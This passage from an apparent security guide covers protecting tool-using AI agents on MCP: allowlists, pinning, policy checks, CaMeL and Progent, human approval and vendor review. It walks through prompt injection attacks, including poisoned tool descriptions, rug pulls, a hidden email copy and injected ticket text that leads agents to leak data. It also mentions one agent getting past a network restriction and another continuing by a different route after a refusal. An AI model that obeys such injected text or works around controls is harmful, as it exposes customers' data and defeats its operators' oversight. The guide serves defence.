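A central list is only as trustworthy as the procedure for changing it. In a sound procedure, one person proposes a change, another approves it, and software then publishes the result. The log should record both names, the reason, and the hash of the list before and after. Microsoft advises treating a tool's description like a system prompt, so for important agents, changes to the description's wording should get the same review as changes to the agent's instructions.

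The company can also use the log to tell drift from tampering. If post_to_forum is on the live list and the log has an approval for it, an authorised person widened the agent's access. If the log has no approval for it, the company has an incident to investigate. Software can check for unapproved changes continuously by comparing the live list's hash with the hash of the last approved list.

If the enforcement point can't read the list or the list fails verification, the safe response is to refuse every call, as Amp does when it can't reach the company's registry. AWS recommends a default-deny policy at the gateway, which blocks any call that no rule permits.

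If the registry failed for an hour, refusal would also stop the support agent for an hour. The company can reduce this risk by letting the enforcement point use its last verified copy of the list for a limited time, perhaps a day. The copy needs an expiry date and a version number. Otherwise, an attacker could cut the connection and present an old, correctly signed list that still permits a tool the company has since removed. The NSA recommends expiry times and replay protection for MCP messages for a similar reason.

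### What the latest MCP specification provides

The protocol includes none of these controls on tool definitions. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), the latest version is that of 28 July 2026. Its changelog lists 21 major and minor changes since the previous version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but none adds a signature, a hash or a re-approval rule for tool definitions.

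The release strengthens the login process through six proposals on authorisation, including one that makes applications check which service issued a login response (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This check helps an application avoid confusing one login service with another, but it doesn't detect whether a tool's description has changed.

The protocol's change notices don't fill this gap. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes that the protocol doesn't require users to approve a changed definition. A hostile server can also change a definition without sending a notice, so an application should compare hashes every time it fetches the list. Shen and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that MCP clients did not alert users to changed definitions.

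The specification now makes pinning easier by forbidding a server's tool list from varying between connections or as a side effect of earlier requests. The list may still change over time or depend on the caller's credentials. A reviewer who connects with the agent's credentials should therefore see the same list as the agent. NSA describes a demonstration in which a server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. Such a server would now break the specification, but a hostile publisher has no reason to comply, so the company still has to check for changes.

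### Which layer can stop which attack

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, sorted 49 attacks by the part of an MCP system that should stop them. For each attack they chose a primary layer, the earliest point at which someone has enough information and authority to prevent it, and a secondary layer that limits the damage if prevention fails. They then judged which of these attacks each of 13 defence products and research tools could address.

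| Layer | Examples of attacks to stop there | Highest coverage by one defence |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and supply chain | Poisoned descriptions, impostor tools, lookalike package names | 100% |
| Server | Weak authentication, hostile results | 50% |
| Network connection | Interception, pointing a trusted identifier at another server | 50% |
| Model | Prompt injection, goal hijacking | 44% |
| Host (the AI application) | Credential theft, attacks that chain several tools | 38% |
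| Client (the component that talks to a server) | Command injection through a flawed client, collection of excess data | 36% |

A rug pull, in which a tool misbehaves only after it has been approved, shows why one layer of control isn't enough. The registry is the primary layer of defense against this attack, but it can examine only what the publisher submits. The attack first becomes visible at the host, where the tool runs as part of a task. In the earlier example, the registry holds the hash for send_email, and the host or gateway has to check the tool against it.

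The percentages need caution because Rostamzadeh and colleagues credited a defence if its design should let it detect, block or limit an attack, without testing whether it does. Their figures also conflict. ToolHive, a system for deploying MCP servers, has 100% coverage at the registry layer in a summary but apparently none in the detailed grid of attacks. According to the text, only one defence has any coverage of the network layer, but two others have 25% in the summary.

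The broad pattern is more believable than any single number. Most of the defences inspect tools before use or monitor them while they run, and ten of the 13 don't cover the network layer at all, even in the summary. At the host layer, no defence covers even two-fifths of the attacks. This gap is awkward because companies have the most control over the host. A company can't repair a publisher's server, but it can decide what its own application loads and which calls it permits.

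The study also uses "tool shadowing" to mean a tool that imitates a trusted one, rather than a description that interferes with another server's tool. A vendor that claims to stop shadowing may mean either attack.

### Description scanners

A scanner reads tool definitions and flags text that looks like an attack. Some scanners search for known phrases, and others use a trained classifier or a language model. MCP-Guard, as Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe it, uses all three in sequence. Fast pattern rules catch obvious cases, a classifier checks for subtler ones, and a language model classifies the uncertain ones, partly to reduce false alarms.

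A buyer needs to know what share of malicious tool definitions a scanner catches and what share of legitimate ones it flags. *MCP-DPT* provides neither figure, because its coverage scores come from judgement about design. A buyer can't tell from a score for "covering" tool poisoning whether the scanner catches nine poisoned descriptions in ten or one in ten.

The false-alarm rate matters because hostile definitions are probably rare, so even a scanner that catches most of them can easily produce mostly false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company scans 1,000 tool definitions, 10 of which are hostile, with a scanner that catches 90% of hostile definitions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The scanner would miss one hostile tool and raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

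Microsoft suggests scanning documentation fields for commands that don't belong there. But a scanner has as much difficulty as the model distinguishing an attacker's email rule from a genuine one, so it may flag both. To decide which is legitimate, the company using the tool needs to know where the tool came from and who is responsible for it.

Scanners have other limits that better detection wouldn't remove. An attacker who can obtain the same scanner can reword a description until it passes. A scan of descriptions also can't find a hostile line in a tool's code, so it would have missed the one in postmark-mcp. And a scan covers only the text the server sent at the time, which is why some products, such as Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan, combine scanning with pinning.

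Scanning is still worth doing during review, because a provenance check can miss a malicious tool if a trusted publisher has lost control of its account. A scanner might also notice a strange sentence that a tired reviewer would miss. But a clean scan shouldn't be enough to put an unknown publisher's tool on the allowlist.

### Whether strict lists push people to ungoverned tools

OpenAI's warning about less governed alternatives applies to strict lists too. If approval takes three weeks, a developer with a deadline may connect an unapproved server from a personal laptop. Adam and colleagues similarly predict that users will quickly disable blanket sandbox restrictions that stop them from working. They present no data on how often this happens, but the worry is reasonable.

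Pinning adds to the workload because ordinary updates also change descriptions. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a practitioner's account, attributes the noise to developers and software packages rather than attackers. In its example, a routine update from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0 rewords three tool descriptions and sets off an alert for each. It recommends sending such changes to a re-approval queue instead of alerting the security team.

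That is sensible as long as the tool stays blocked while it waits. An attacker can raise a version number as easily as an honest publisher can, and the hostile version of postmark-mcp looked like an ordinary update. For urgent tools, the harness could keep giving the model the approved description from day 1 while the owner reviews the new one. The agent could keep working without reading the changed text, provided the input format hasn't changed. This wouldn't protect against a change in the tool's code.

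The amount of work depends mostly on the number of tools. If each definition changes once a month and a review takes 15 minutes, reviewing the support agent's five tools takes 75 minutes a month. At the same rate, 500 tools would take 125 hours. A company that finds pinning too much work may have more tools than it can run responsibly, and removing some would reduce both the workload and the risk.

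Controls can also vary with the data, and the NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the information they handle, with public tools for public data and tighter control over access to private data. A developer could then try a new weather server the same afternoon on a machine with no customer records, while the support agent would get only tools that had passed a full review. Companies can make the approved way of getting tools convenient as well as compulsory. Claude Code lets administrators supply servers alongside those that users add, according to Anthropic, and Cline can keep company-provided servers switched on for everyone.

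A company can check whether its allowlist is too strict by tracking how long approvals take and how many unapproved servers its network scans find. If both rise, adding reviewers or removing tools will probably improve security more than tightening the rules again.

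## Controls on what a permitted call can do

An approved tool can still do harm even if the allowlist is accurate, pinned and safe from tampering. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only. Instructions injected into a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to email that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the filename all look fine, and the email breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

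*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access it needs, into five levels for agents. The first covers which tools the agent can see, and it is the only level that a list of tool names addresses. The other four cover whether the current step needs the tool, what arguments the call carries, how much data comes back to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives.

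The model can't be responsible for the other four. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which all 13 frontier models sometimes followed injected instructions. Over 272,000 attempts, the attacks succeeded 0.5% to 8.5% of the time, depending on the model.

### The decision on one send_email call

Suppose the support agent proposes sending an email. The company has verified which customer filed the ticket, and the harness has recorded everything the agent read during this run. The enforcement point could then permit the call only if it meets five conditions.

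| Condition | What has to be true | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The run has an open ticket and hasn't yet replied to it | Refuse |
| Arguments | The call has one recipient, a subject and a plain-text body of limited length, with no copy field, attachment or link | Refuse |
| Recipient | The address is the one in the verified customer's account | Refuse |
| Records | The run has read no other customer's record | Hold for a person |
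| Untrusted text | No outside text has entered the context, or the run has read no sensitive fields such as payment details | Hold for a person |

An ordinary reply about a late parcel meets the conditions. An email copied to an archive, as the courier tool's invented rule requires, fails the check on arguments. If text in a ticket leads the agent to look up someone else's record, the fourth condition holds the reply, even though it would go to the right address.

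The last two conditions depend on what the agent has read rather than what the email contains, because an attacker could have the model reword or encode private data so that a search of the body would miss it. An attacker could also have the model misreport what it has read, so the harness has to keep that record itself. The harness marks the run as soon as read_ticket returns, and nothing the model writes can remove the mark.

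Developers often check the values users type but not the ones the model generates, because they assume a model can't produce malformed output. AWS lists this as a common mistake, since injected text can reach a tool through the model's values. AWS also treats rate limits as a security control. A limit on emails per hour gives people time to react if an injected instruction or a runaway loop makes the agent try to send hundreds.

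These conditions can also block legitimate calls. A customer who writes in after losing access to an old email account will get no reply, because the only permitted address is the old one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure false refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks a control prevents.

The conditions also barely restrict the message's content. A ticket could still lead the agent to send the right customer a plain email promising a refund that the company doesn't owe.

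### Credentials that last for one task

Many agents hold a permanent credential that works for every task. OpenAI recommends instead creating a token for each task, tied to the agent and to the person or system that started the work. The harness exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each meant for one system.

The support agent might have a credential that lets it read one customer's record, works only with the customer database and expires after ten minutes. The credential should stay outside the model's context so that injected text cannot make the model repeat it.

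The database itself then has to check the credential. OpenAI advises companies to authorise each action at the affected system and place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For example, a refund system should enforce its own maximum payment, whatever the agent or gateway has approved.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't guarantee any of this. In May 2026, the NSA noted that authorisation in MCP was optional and that the core specification didn't require tokens to expire or rotate. It warned that someone who hijacks a session could impersonate a legitimate client.

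A scoped credential doesn't restrict the purpose for which an agent uses it. A credential that lets the agent read a customer's record to answer a ticket would also let it read that record for an attacker who has taken over the customer's email account.

### Isolating files, processes and network

A tool is a program, so it can read files or open connections without the model proposing any call. Isolation limits what it can do. The NSA recommends confining each tool with the operating system's security features and sending outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only specific addresses and methods.

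The support agent's tools need very little access. They could run under a separate account that can't start other programs, change the agent's configuration or open files outside a temporary folder. The proxy would let them contact only the ticket system, the customer database and the mail service, so hostile code in the manual search tool couldn't send what it found anywhere else.

A malicious tool could still misuse a destination that a network filter permits. Such a filter would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the copy sent to the hidden recipient goes through the same email service as the genuine message. A company that runs its own mail server could catch the hidden recipient there by comparing each outgoing message with the call that the enforcement point permitted.

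OpenAI reported in September 2026 that one of its agents got past a network restriction with no outside attacker involved, so these limits also have to hold against the agent's own errors. A harness doesn't provide these limits automatically. OpenAI warns in its guide that isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it.

### Separating the reader from the sender

The company could also split the support agent in two. One agent reads tickets and has no other tools. The other looks up customers and sends email but never sees a ticket.

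Separating the reader from the sender works only if no untrusted text passes between them. If the reader summarizes a ticket for the sender, an injected instruction can survive in the summary, and the sender will treat it as trusted. The NSA describes this happening in chains of agents, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input.

The reader should therefore return only values that the harness can check, such as a category from a fixed list ("late parcel", "refund", "password", "other") and an order number that belongs to the verified customer. The sender uses these to choose an approved reply and fill in the details. The sender can't answer unusual questions, so tickets marked "other" go to a person.

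An attacker still has some influence because the ticket determines the category. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls the general problem branch steering, in which returned data pushes the agent down a path that is part of the legitimate plan but suits the attacker. If "refund" leads to an automatic payment, an attacker only has to write a ticket that gets placed in that category, so the payment needs its own check.

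### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

Fixed categories are too rigid for many jobs. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the separation but lets free text through as data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a short program that sets out the whole task. It doesn't see any outside text.
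2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from outside text, such as an order number, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the result with a tag that records where it came from and who may receive it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags on the arguments.

Suppose a ticket contains an instruction to email every customer record to a stranger. The planning model never receives that text, so the program has no such step. The ticket can only change a value, for example by supplying the stranger's address where the program expects the customer's. The tag shows that the address came from a ticket, so the policy can block private data from being sent there.

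Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo. In this benchmark, agents do everyday tasks in simulated environments while an attacker plants instructions in the data they read. The banking part has 16 tasks with nine attacks on each, and they ran everything up to three times with two models. The first row of results comes from runs without attacks.

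| | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 66.7% and 70.8% | 37.5% with both models |
| Attacks that succeeded | 5 of 622 finished runs | 0 of 588 finished runs |

The policy checks stopped the last few attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The exact loss is uncertain with only 16 tasks, though Garby and colleagues cite another test in which CaMeL completed just 7 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies on. Separating the two models provided most of the security in the banking test. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairings, the attacker needed a tool that the planned program would never call.

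A company may not want to recover all the work lost to security checks. Some AgentDojo tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which a policy against untrusted instructions should prevent. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose plans can explicitly accept a particular piece of untrusted data. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Data tracking can establish that the payment details came from the file, but not whether the file is genuine.

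Other work found much weaker protection than the banking results alone would suggest. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that alter the data an agent relies on instead of giving it instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's separation alone and 23.1% with its normal policies as well.

Garby and colleagues also found ways for secrets to leak past CaMeL's tags. Suppose a program changes a flag only when an account balance is low. CaMeL tags the flag as secret when it changes. If the balance is high, the flag stays unchanged and untagged, so the program can send an email that depends on it, and the recipient learns that the balance is high. Each run reveals very little, but repeated runs can reveal more.

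CaMeL also must plan before it sees the data, which is hard when the agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapted the design for such agents, which kept up to 57% of their performance.

### Progent: a policy for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a policy check between the agent and its tools without changing the agent's design. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow send_email only when the recipient is the customer's address. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason to the agent, so that it can continue the task another way.

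Nobody could write a separate policy by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model draft one from the user's task before the agent reads anything else. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more, but a hostile email could cause it to propose a rule that helps the attacker. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the old and new policies. It applies the new policy automatically if that policy permits no additional calls, and otherwise requires approval.

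Shi and colleagues tested Progent on all four parts of AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, using GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The test automatically approved every proposed policy expansion, as a careless user might, so these results are better than they first appear. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the policies, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would always notice a malicious address.

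Progent's figures can't be compared directly with CaMeL's because the models and tasks were different. Progent also offers weaker guarantees than CaMeL. It checks each call's arguments but doesn't track where their contents came from, so a rule restricting the recipient would still let the agent put another customer's record in the message body. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the access a task needs, and they left two such AgentDojo attacks out of their tests. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, which people can easily get wrong.

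Benchmark results also depend on which attacks the benchmark uses. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks against each defence instead of reusing a fixed set. The detector PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but 8.2% of the new ones succeeded. *AutoDojo* also found that attacks work better when the user leaves more to the agent. On banking tasks with an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, they succeeded 66.7% of the time for the most open requests and 13.9% for fully specified ones. An agent with a narrow job is easier to protect and to write a policy for.

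Neither CaMeL nor Progent is designed to stop a poisoned tool description. CaMeL's planning model needs descriptions of the tools before it can write a program, and Progent's policy model receives the tool definitions together with the user's request. Both designs treat this material as trusted, so they rely on the company to review and pin it beforehand. In the ASB tests, most of Progent's failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of genuine ones.

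### Human approval

A person who reviews a call before it runs could catch problems that no rule describes, such as an unjustified refund. But approval prompts often give people too little information to judge the call. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed the prompts in agent products and found that most show a raw command on a single line.

People stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. Of these 105, 80 involved actions that were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session, and 31 involved uninformative prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather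 than growing trust.

Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of better prompts by asking 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each. Half of the requests were unsafe, and each volunteer saw one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
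| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last display shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. Reviewers can compare this with the user's rule on the same screen.

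The main improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two displays is less certain, because after statistical adjustment it could be anything from a 20-point reduction in unsafe approvals to a 4-point increase. The volunteers knew they were reviewing an agent's requests, and half of those requests were unsafe, so they were probably more alert than someone who sees one bad request a month.

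Even with the best display, reviewers let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, so the Progent tests' assumption of an attentive reviewer isn't realistic. Reviewing the support agent's 200 replies a day at 33 seconds each would also take nearly two hours, and at the study's rates the reviewer would wrongly refuse about 28 of them.

Human approval is more useful when automatic checks handle the routine calls and a person reviews only the few that remain. In the send_email decision, those are the replies that fail one of the last two conditions. The approval prompt should show the recipient, the effect and the reason the call was held. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the action can be undone, so that people can focus on those that can't.

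An approval should cover exactly the call that the person reviewed, and a refusal has to stop the agent from doing the same thing another way. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. If a person refuses to let an agent email data to a stranger, the enforcement point should block every other way of sending that data to the same recipient.

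Software may enforce a rule more reliably than a person if the company can write the rule down. Hossain and colleagues also let their monitor block actions by itself, and the share of unsafe actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor still missed about a tenth of the violations in testing, and a reviewer who relies on its summaries will miss them too.

### Logs, stopping and revoking

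In several of the attacks described earlier, the log showed only normal tool calls, so a useful log has to connect each call with what led to it. OpenAI's minimum for such a log includes the person who started the work, the agent and task, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approval, and the result. The NSA would also record the exact arguments and, where possible, a hash of the output.

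If the support agent sent a suspicious email, an investigator could use the log to see which ticket the agent had read, which record it had opened, which version of the allowlist was in force and who had approved the message. The log usually needs only references to tickets and records, since full copies would create another store of private data for someone to steal.

Once the company finds a problem, it has to both stop the agent's task and revoke its credentials. A credential that the agent has already received may remain valid after the task stops, and work already under way may continue after the credential is revoked.

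Suppose the support agent gets a ten-minute database credential at 10:00 and a hostile tool copies it. The company stops the agent at 10:04, but the attacker can keep reading the customer's record until 10:10 unless the database rejects the credential. If the company instead revokes only the database credential, the agent still has the record in its context and can use its mail credential to email the record out. Responders therefore need to stop the run and revoke both credentials, then check what data has already leaked.

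Researchers have given revocation little attention. Chen and colleagues found it was one of the weakest areas in the work they reviewed, along with controls for agents in operation. Short expiry times limit the damage when responders miss a credential.

### What each control limits

No control in this table prevents all three threats, and several depend on other controls in the table. Even with all of them in place, the agent can still cause some damage.

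| Control | Threat it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned tools on a managed allowlist | Tool injection through new or changed definitions, and allowlist tampering | Harmful use of an approved tool, and changes to a remote server's code |
| Checks on arguments and destinations | Injected calls to the wrong recipient, and surplus reach within a tool | False or harmful text in a permitted message |
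| Short-lived credentials for one task, checked by the target system | Extra calls made possible by tampering or sprawl | Misuse within the task, and calls to an attacker's own server |
| Isolation of files, processes and network | Hostile tool code, changes to the agent's configuration, and the agent's own errors | Data leaving through a permitted destination |
| Separate reading and sending agents | Instructions hidden in tickets and other tool results | False values, and any free text that passes between the agents |
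| Data tracking, as in CaMeL | Theft through combinations of tools | Altered data and poisoned tool descriptions, with many legitimate tasks blocked |
| A policy for each task, as in Progent | Injected calls, and capability sprawl during a task | Harm through calls the task needs, and expansions approved by mistake |
| Human approval | Rare, serious actions that no rule describes | Unsafe requests that look ordinary, and tired reviewers |
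| Logging, stopping and revoking | The duration of any of the three threats | Harm completed before anyone responds |

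## What a procurement reviewer should ask for and test

A vendor may claim that its agent has all of these controls. A procurement reviewer has to check the claim before the company signs a contract, often in limited time and without seeing the product's source code.

### What a reviewer can establish before purchase

A reviewer can find out which tools the vendor gives the model, who can edit the allowlist, and what each credential gives access to. The reviewer can also test whether an enforcement point blocks a particular call.

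No review can establish that the model will always resist hostile text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six security agencies in five countries, warns that existing tests of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. The agencies say these gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible", and that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

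An agent that passes every test may still fail in use. Suppose a vendor shows the support agent ignoring all 100 hostile tickets in a test. An agent that fails 3% of the time would still pass 100 independent tickets about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so the test can't confidently rule out a failure rate just under 3%. Passing 1,000 tickets without a failure would lower that figure to about 0.3%, but only for attacks like the ones tested.

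A fixed rule in an enforcement point is easier to test than the model's behavior because it doesn't depend on chance. If the gateway is supposed to refuse every recipient except the customer's verified address, the reviewer can try a different address, a second recipient and a copy field. The reviewer will learn more about the rule from those three attempts than about the model from 100 hostile tickets. Someone with a week for the review should therefore use most of it to test controls outside the model.

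The reviewer also can't test changes the vendor will make after the sale or inspect the code behind a remote tool, so the contract has to cover both.

### How duties divide between vendor and buyer

Who has to secure what depends mostly on who runs the agent. The table follows the division in OpenAI's guide.

| Duty | Agent on the vendor's platform | Agent on the buyer's own systems |
|---|---|---|
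| Secure the harness and the machines it runs on | Vendor | Buyer |
| Keep customers' data apart on shared services | Vendor | Model provider, for data sent to the model |
| Protect stored credentials | Vendor, if its platform holds them | Buyer |
| Limit what each credential can open | Buyer | Buyer |
| Choose the agent's data and tools | Buyer | Buyer |
| Decide which actions need approval | Buyer | Buyer |

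OpenAI sells both models and agent platforms, so it has an interest in how these duties are divided. But the division is sensible, because it mostly gives each duty to whoever can make the necessary changes. For example, a vendor can't decide whether a company's support agent should read contracts.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the vendor and the company each run part of the system. The support agent might run on the vendor's platform while the connector to the customer database runs inside the company's network. OpenAI points out that the company remains responsible for the connector even though a remote agent sends the requests. The vendor may assume the database will refuse excessive lookups, while the company assumes the platform will. The reviewer can prevent this by writing down one owner for each control.

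Comparing what each supplier excludes can also reveal threats that neither covers. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers a server for Vault, the company's product for storing passwords and keys. It lists tools that change after approval as a threat but excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model, which is reasonable because HashiCorp doesn't supply the model. But if the agent's vendor excludes third-party servers, neither supplier has accepted responsibility for a model that follows a hostile tool description.

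The operator of an MCP server should ensure that it rejects tokens issued for other services. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns against accepting such tokens and notes that the protocol forbids a server from passing them on. A reviewer can test whether the server rejects them by sending it a valid token for a different service.

### The dispute over command execution in MCP

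In April 2026, the security company OX Security published an account of its disagreement with Anthropic over who must secure a basic function of MCP. Some MCP servers run on the same machine as the agent. The application's configuration contains the command that starts each one, and MCP's software development kit (SDK), the library that developers build on, runs it. The application and the server then communicate through a channel called stdio.

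OX found that the SDK runs whatever command it receives. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the user gets an error message, but the command has already run.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a design flaw in the official SDKs that every developer who uses them inherits. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten vulnerabilities in products built on MCP. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes their argument that tens of thousands of developers who aren't security engineers can't each be expected to find and fix the problem. OX wanted Anthropic to limit the SDKs to an allowlist of commands, or to commands predefined in a fixed file.

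Anthropic declined, telling OX that "we do not consider this a valid security vulnerability" because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file, according to ITPro. OX reports that Anthropic also held developers responsible for checking the input. TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* (2026) reports that Microsoft and LangChain, which makes a popular framework for building agents, also called the behaviour intentional.

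Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a local server is a program somebody has chosen to run, so a malicious one can already execute code on the machine. The stdio channel "is not a sandbox", and anyone who runs a server with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation themselves. The maintainers had openly acknowledged this in their meeting notes of 31 March 2026, quoted by the security company Cantina: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." Cantina also notes that applications with one-click setup for local servers must show the exact command and get the user's approval.

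Anthropic's argument works well for a developer who types a command on their own laptop, but badly when the command comes from someone else. LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, let anyone on the internet submit a command without logging in, and TechTalks reports that OX found more than 915 publicly accessible copies. In the code editor Windsurf, a hostile web page could lead the agent to change the configuration, and the editor ran the new command without asking. Nobody gave permission in either case. Anthropic could fairly reply that LangFlow and Windsurf chose to expose the function in this way.

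OX's preferred fix would also have left gaps. One of the ten vulnerabilities it reported, in a product called Upsonic, let an attacker bypass a command allowlist by changing a permitted command's arguments. A more modest proposal, which OX's Moshe Siman Tov Bustan described to TechTalks, would block arbitrary commands by default and let developers enable them with a clearly named setting. This seems worth doing because it would add very little work for developers who need the function and make carelessly built products easier to spot.

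OX's estimates of scale are weaker than its demonstrations. It cites 150 million downloads, but download counts are a poor measure of users, as they were for postmark-mcp. Its figure of 200,000 vulnerable instances is an upper limit. OX also sells products that detect the problem. The vulnerabilities in named products are stronger evidence, and OX listed only three of the ten as patched when it published.

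A buyer's contract is with the agent's vendor, so the reviewer can question the vendor without deciding who was right. Anthropic had already donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body the previous December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*, and the protocol's maintainers have declined this duty in writing. The reviewer should therefore ask the vendor who can supply the command that starts a local server, whether the command has to come from a fixed list, and which account runs it. Saying that the product follows the MCP standard doesn't answer any of these questions.

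### Questions to ask a vendor

The last column contains answers that may well be true but leave the question open.

| Threat | Question | Evidence that answers it | Answer that should not satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool injection | Can a changed tool definition reach the model before someone approves it? | A staging test, with a copy of the exact text the model received | "We scan every tool for malicious content." |
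| Tool injection | Who can connect a server or choose the command that starts one? | Exported user permissions, and a refused attempt from an ordinary account | "Users have to approve new servers." |
| Tool injection | Who reviewed each third-party tool, and which version? | Review records with versions and dates | "They all come from a well-known marketplace." |
| Allowlist tampering | Which accounts can change the allowlist? | Its access permissions and recent change history | "We instruct the agent not to change its settings." |
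| Allowlist tampering | What does each entry match? | The exported list, and a refused server with the same name as an approved one | "We support allowlists." |
| Allowlist tampering | What happens if the list is missing or unreachable? | A test of each case in which the agent's calls fail | "The service has 99.9% uptime." |
| Capability sprawl | What could each tool and credential do, including those the agent never uses? | A tool list from the running system, and the permissions recorded in each target system | "The agent only uses what it needs." |
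| Capability sprawl | Which tools could together send private data out? | A map of data flows, with a test of each outward route | "A person approves every email." |
| Capability sprawl | What happens to access that nobody uses? | Expiry dates, and examples of access the vendor has removed | "We review permissions regularly." |
| All three | Can you trace one action back to its cause? | A reconstruction from the logs by someone who didn't see the action | "We log every tool call." |

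A marketplace listing doesn't show that an MCP server has had a security review. OX submitted a harmless test package to 11 directories of MCP servers, and nine published it without a security review, according to TechTalks. GitHub's directory rejected it.

These questions don't cover everything that could go wrong with an MCP product. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) sorts MCP threats into twelve categories, which also include failures of network isolation and missing limits on resource use. A reviewer can use the categories to check for gaps in a longer questionnaire.

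### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Suppose the vendor claims the support agent can look up only the customer who filed the ticket. The reviewer could get four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

A written statement commits the vendor to the claim, and the company can put it in the contract, but it doesn't show that the control exists.

An exported configuration lets the reviewer see whether the rule compares customer numbers or merely permits lookup_customer. But the file may come from a different environment, and some products approve certain calls before checking their rules.

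A vendor's demonstration in which the gateway blocks a request for another customer's record shows that the rule works in a case the vendor picked. The reviewer can learn more by choosing the customer number and checking the database's own log for any lookup that got through.

An independent test is strongest because someone other than the vendor chooses the test cases. The buyer can run it or hire a firm to run it. If the vendor supplies a report it paid for, the reviewer should check which version the testers examined, what they left out, and which problems remain unfixed.

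This order has exceptions. A configuration exported this morning may be better evidence than an independent test of last year's product.

AWS's five maturity levels apply a similar idea to the controls. At the first level, the agent decides which calls to make through its own reasoning. At the second, the agent has its own identity and limited permissions. The third adds a central gateway and a version-controlled registry, and the fourth adds a policy outside the model that checks every call. At the fifth, the company continuously tests the controls with simulated attacks and automatically checks for settings that have drifted.

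AWS sells such services and names its own products in its descriptions of the top three levels, so a reviewer should accept equivalents from other suppliers. It's better to grade each control separately and ask for the evidence behind each grade, because a single overall level can hide a weakness. For example, a vendor might have a level-four policy on calls but a level-two list of tools that nobody enforces.

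### Five acceptance tests

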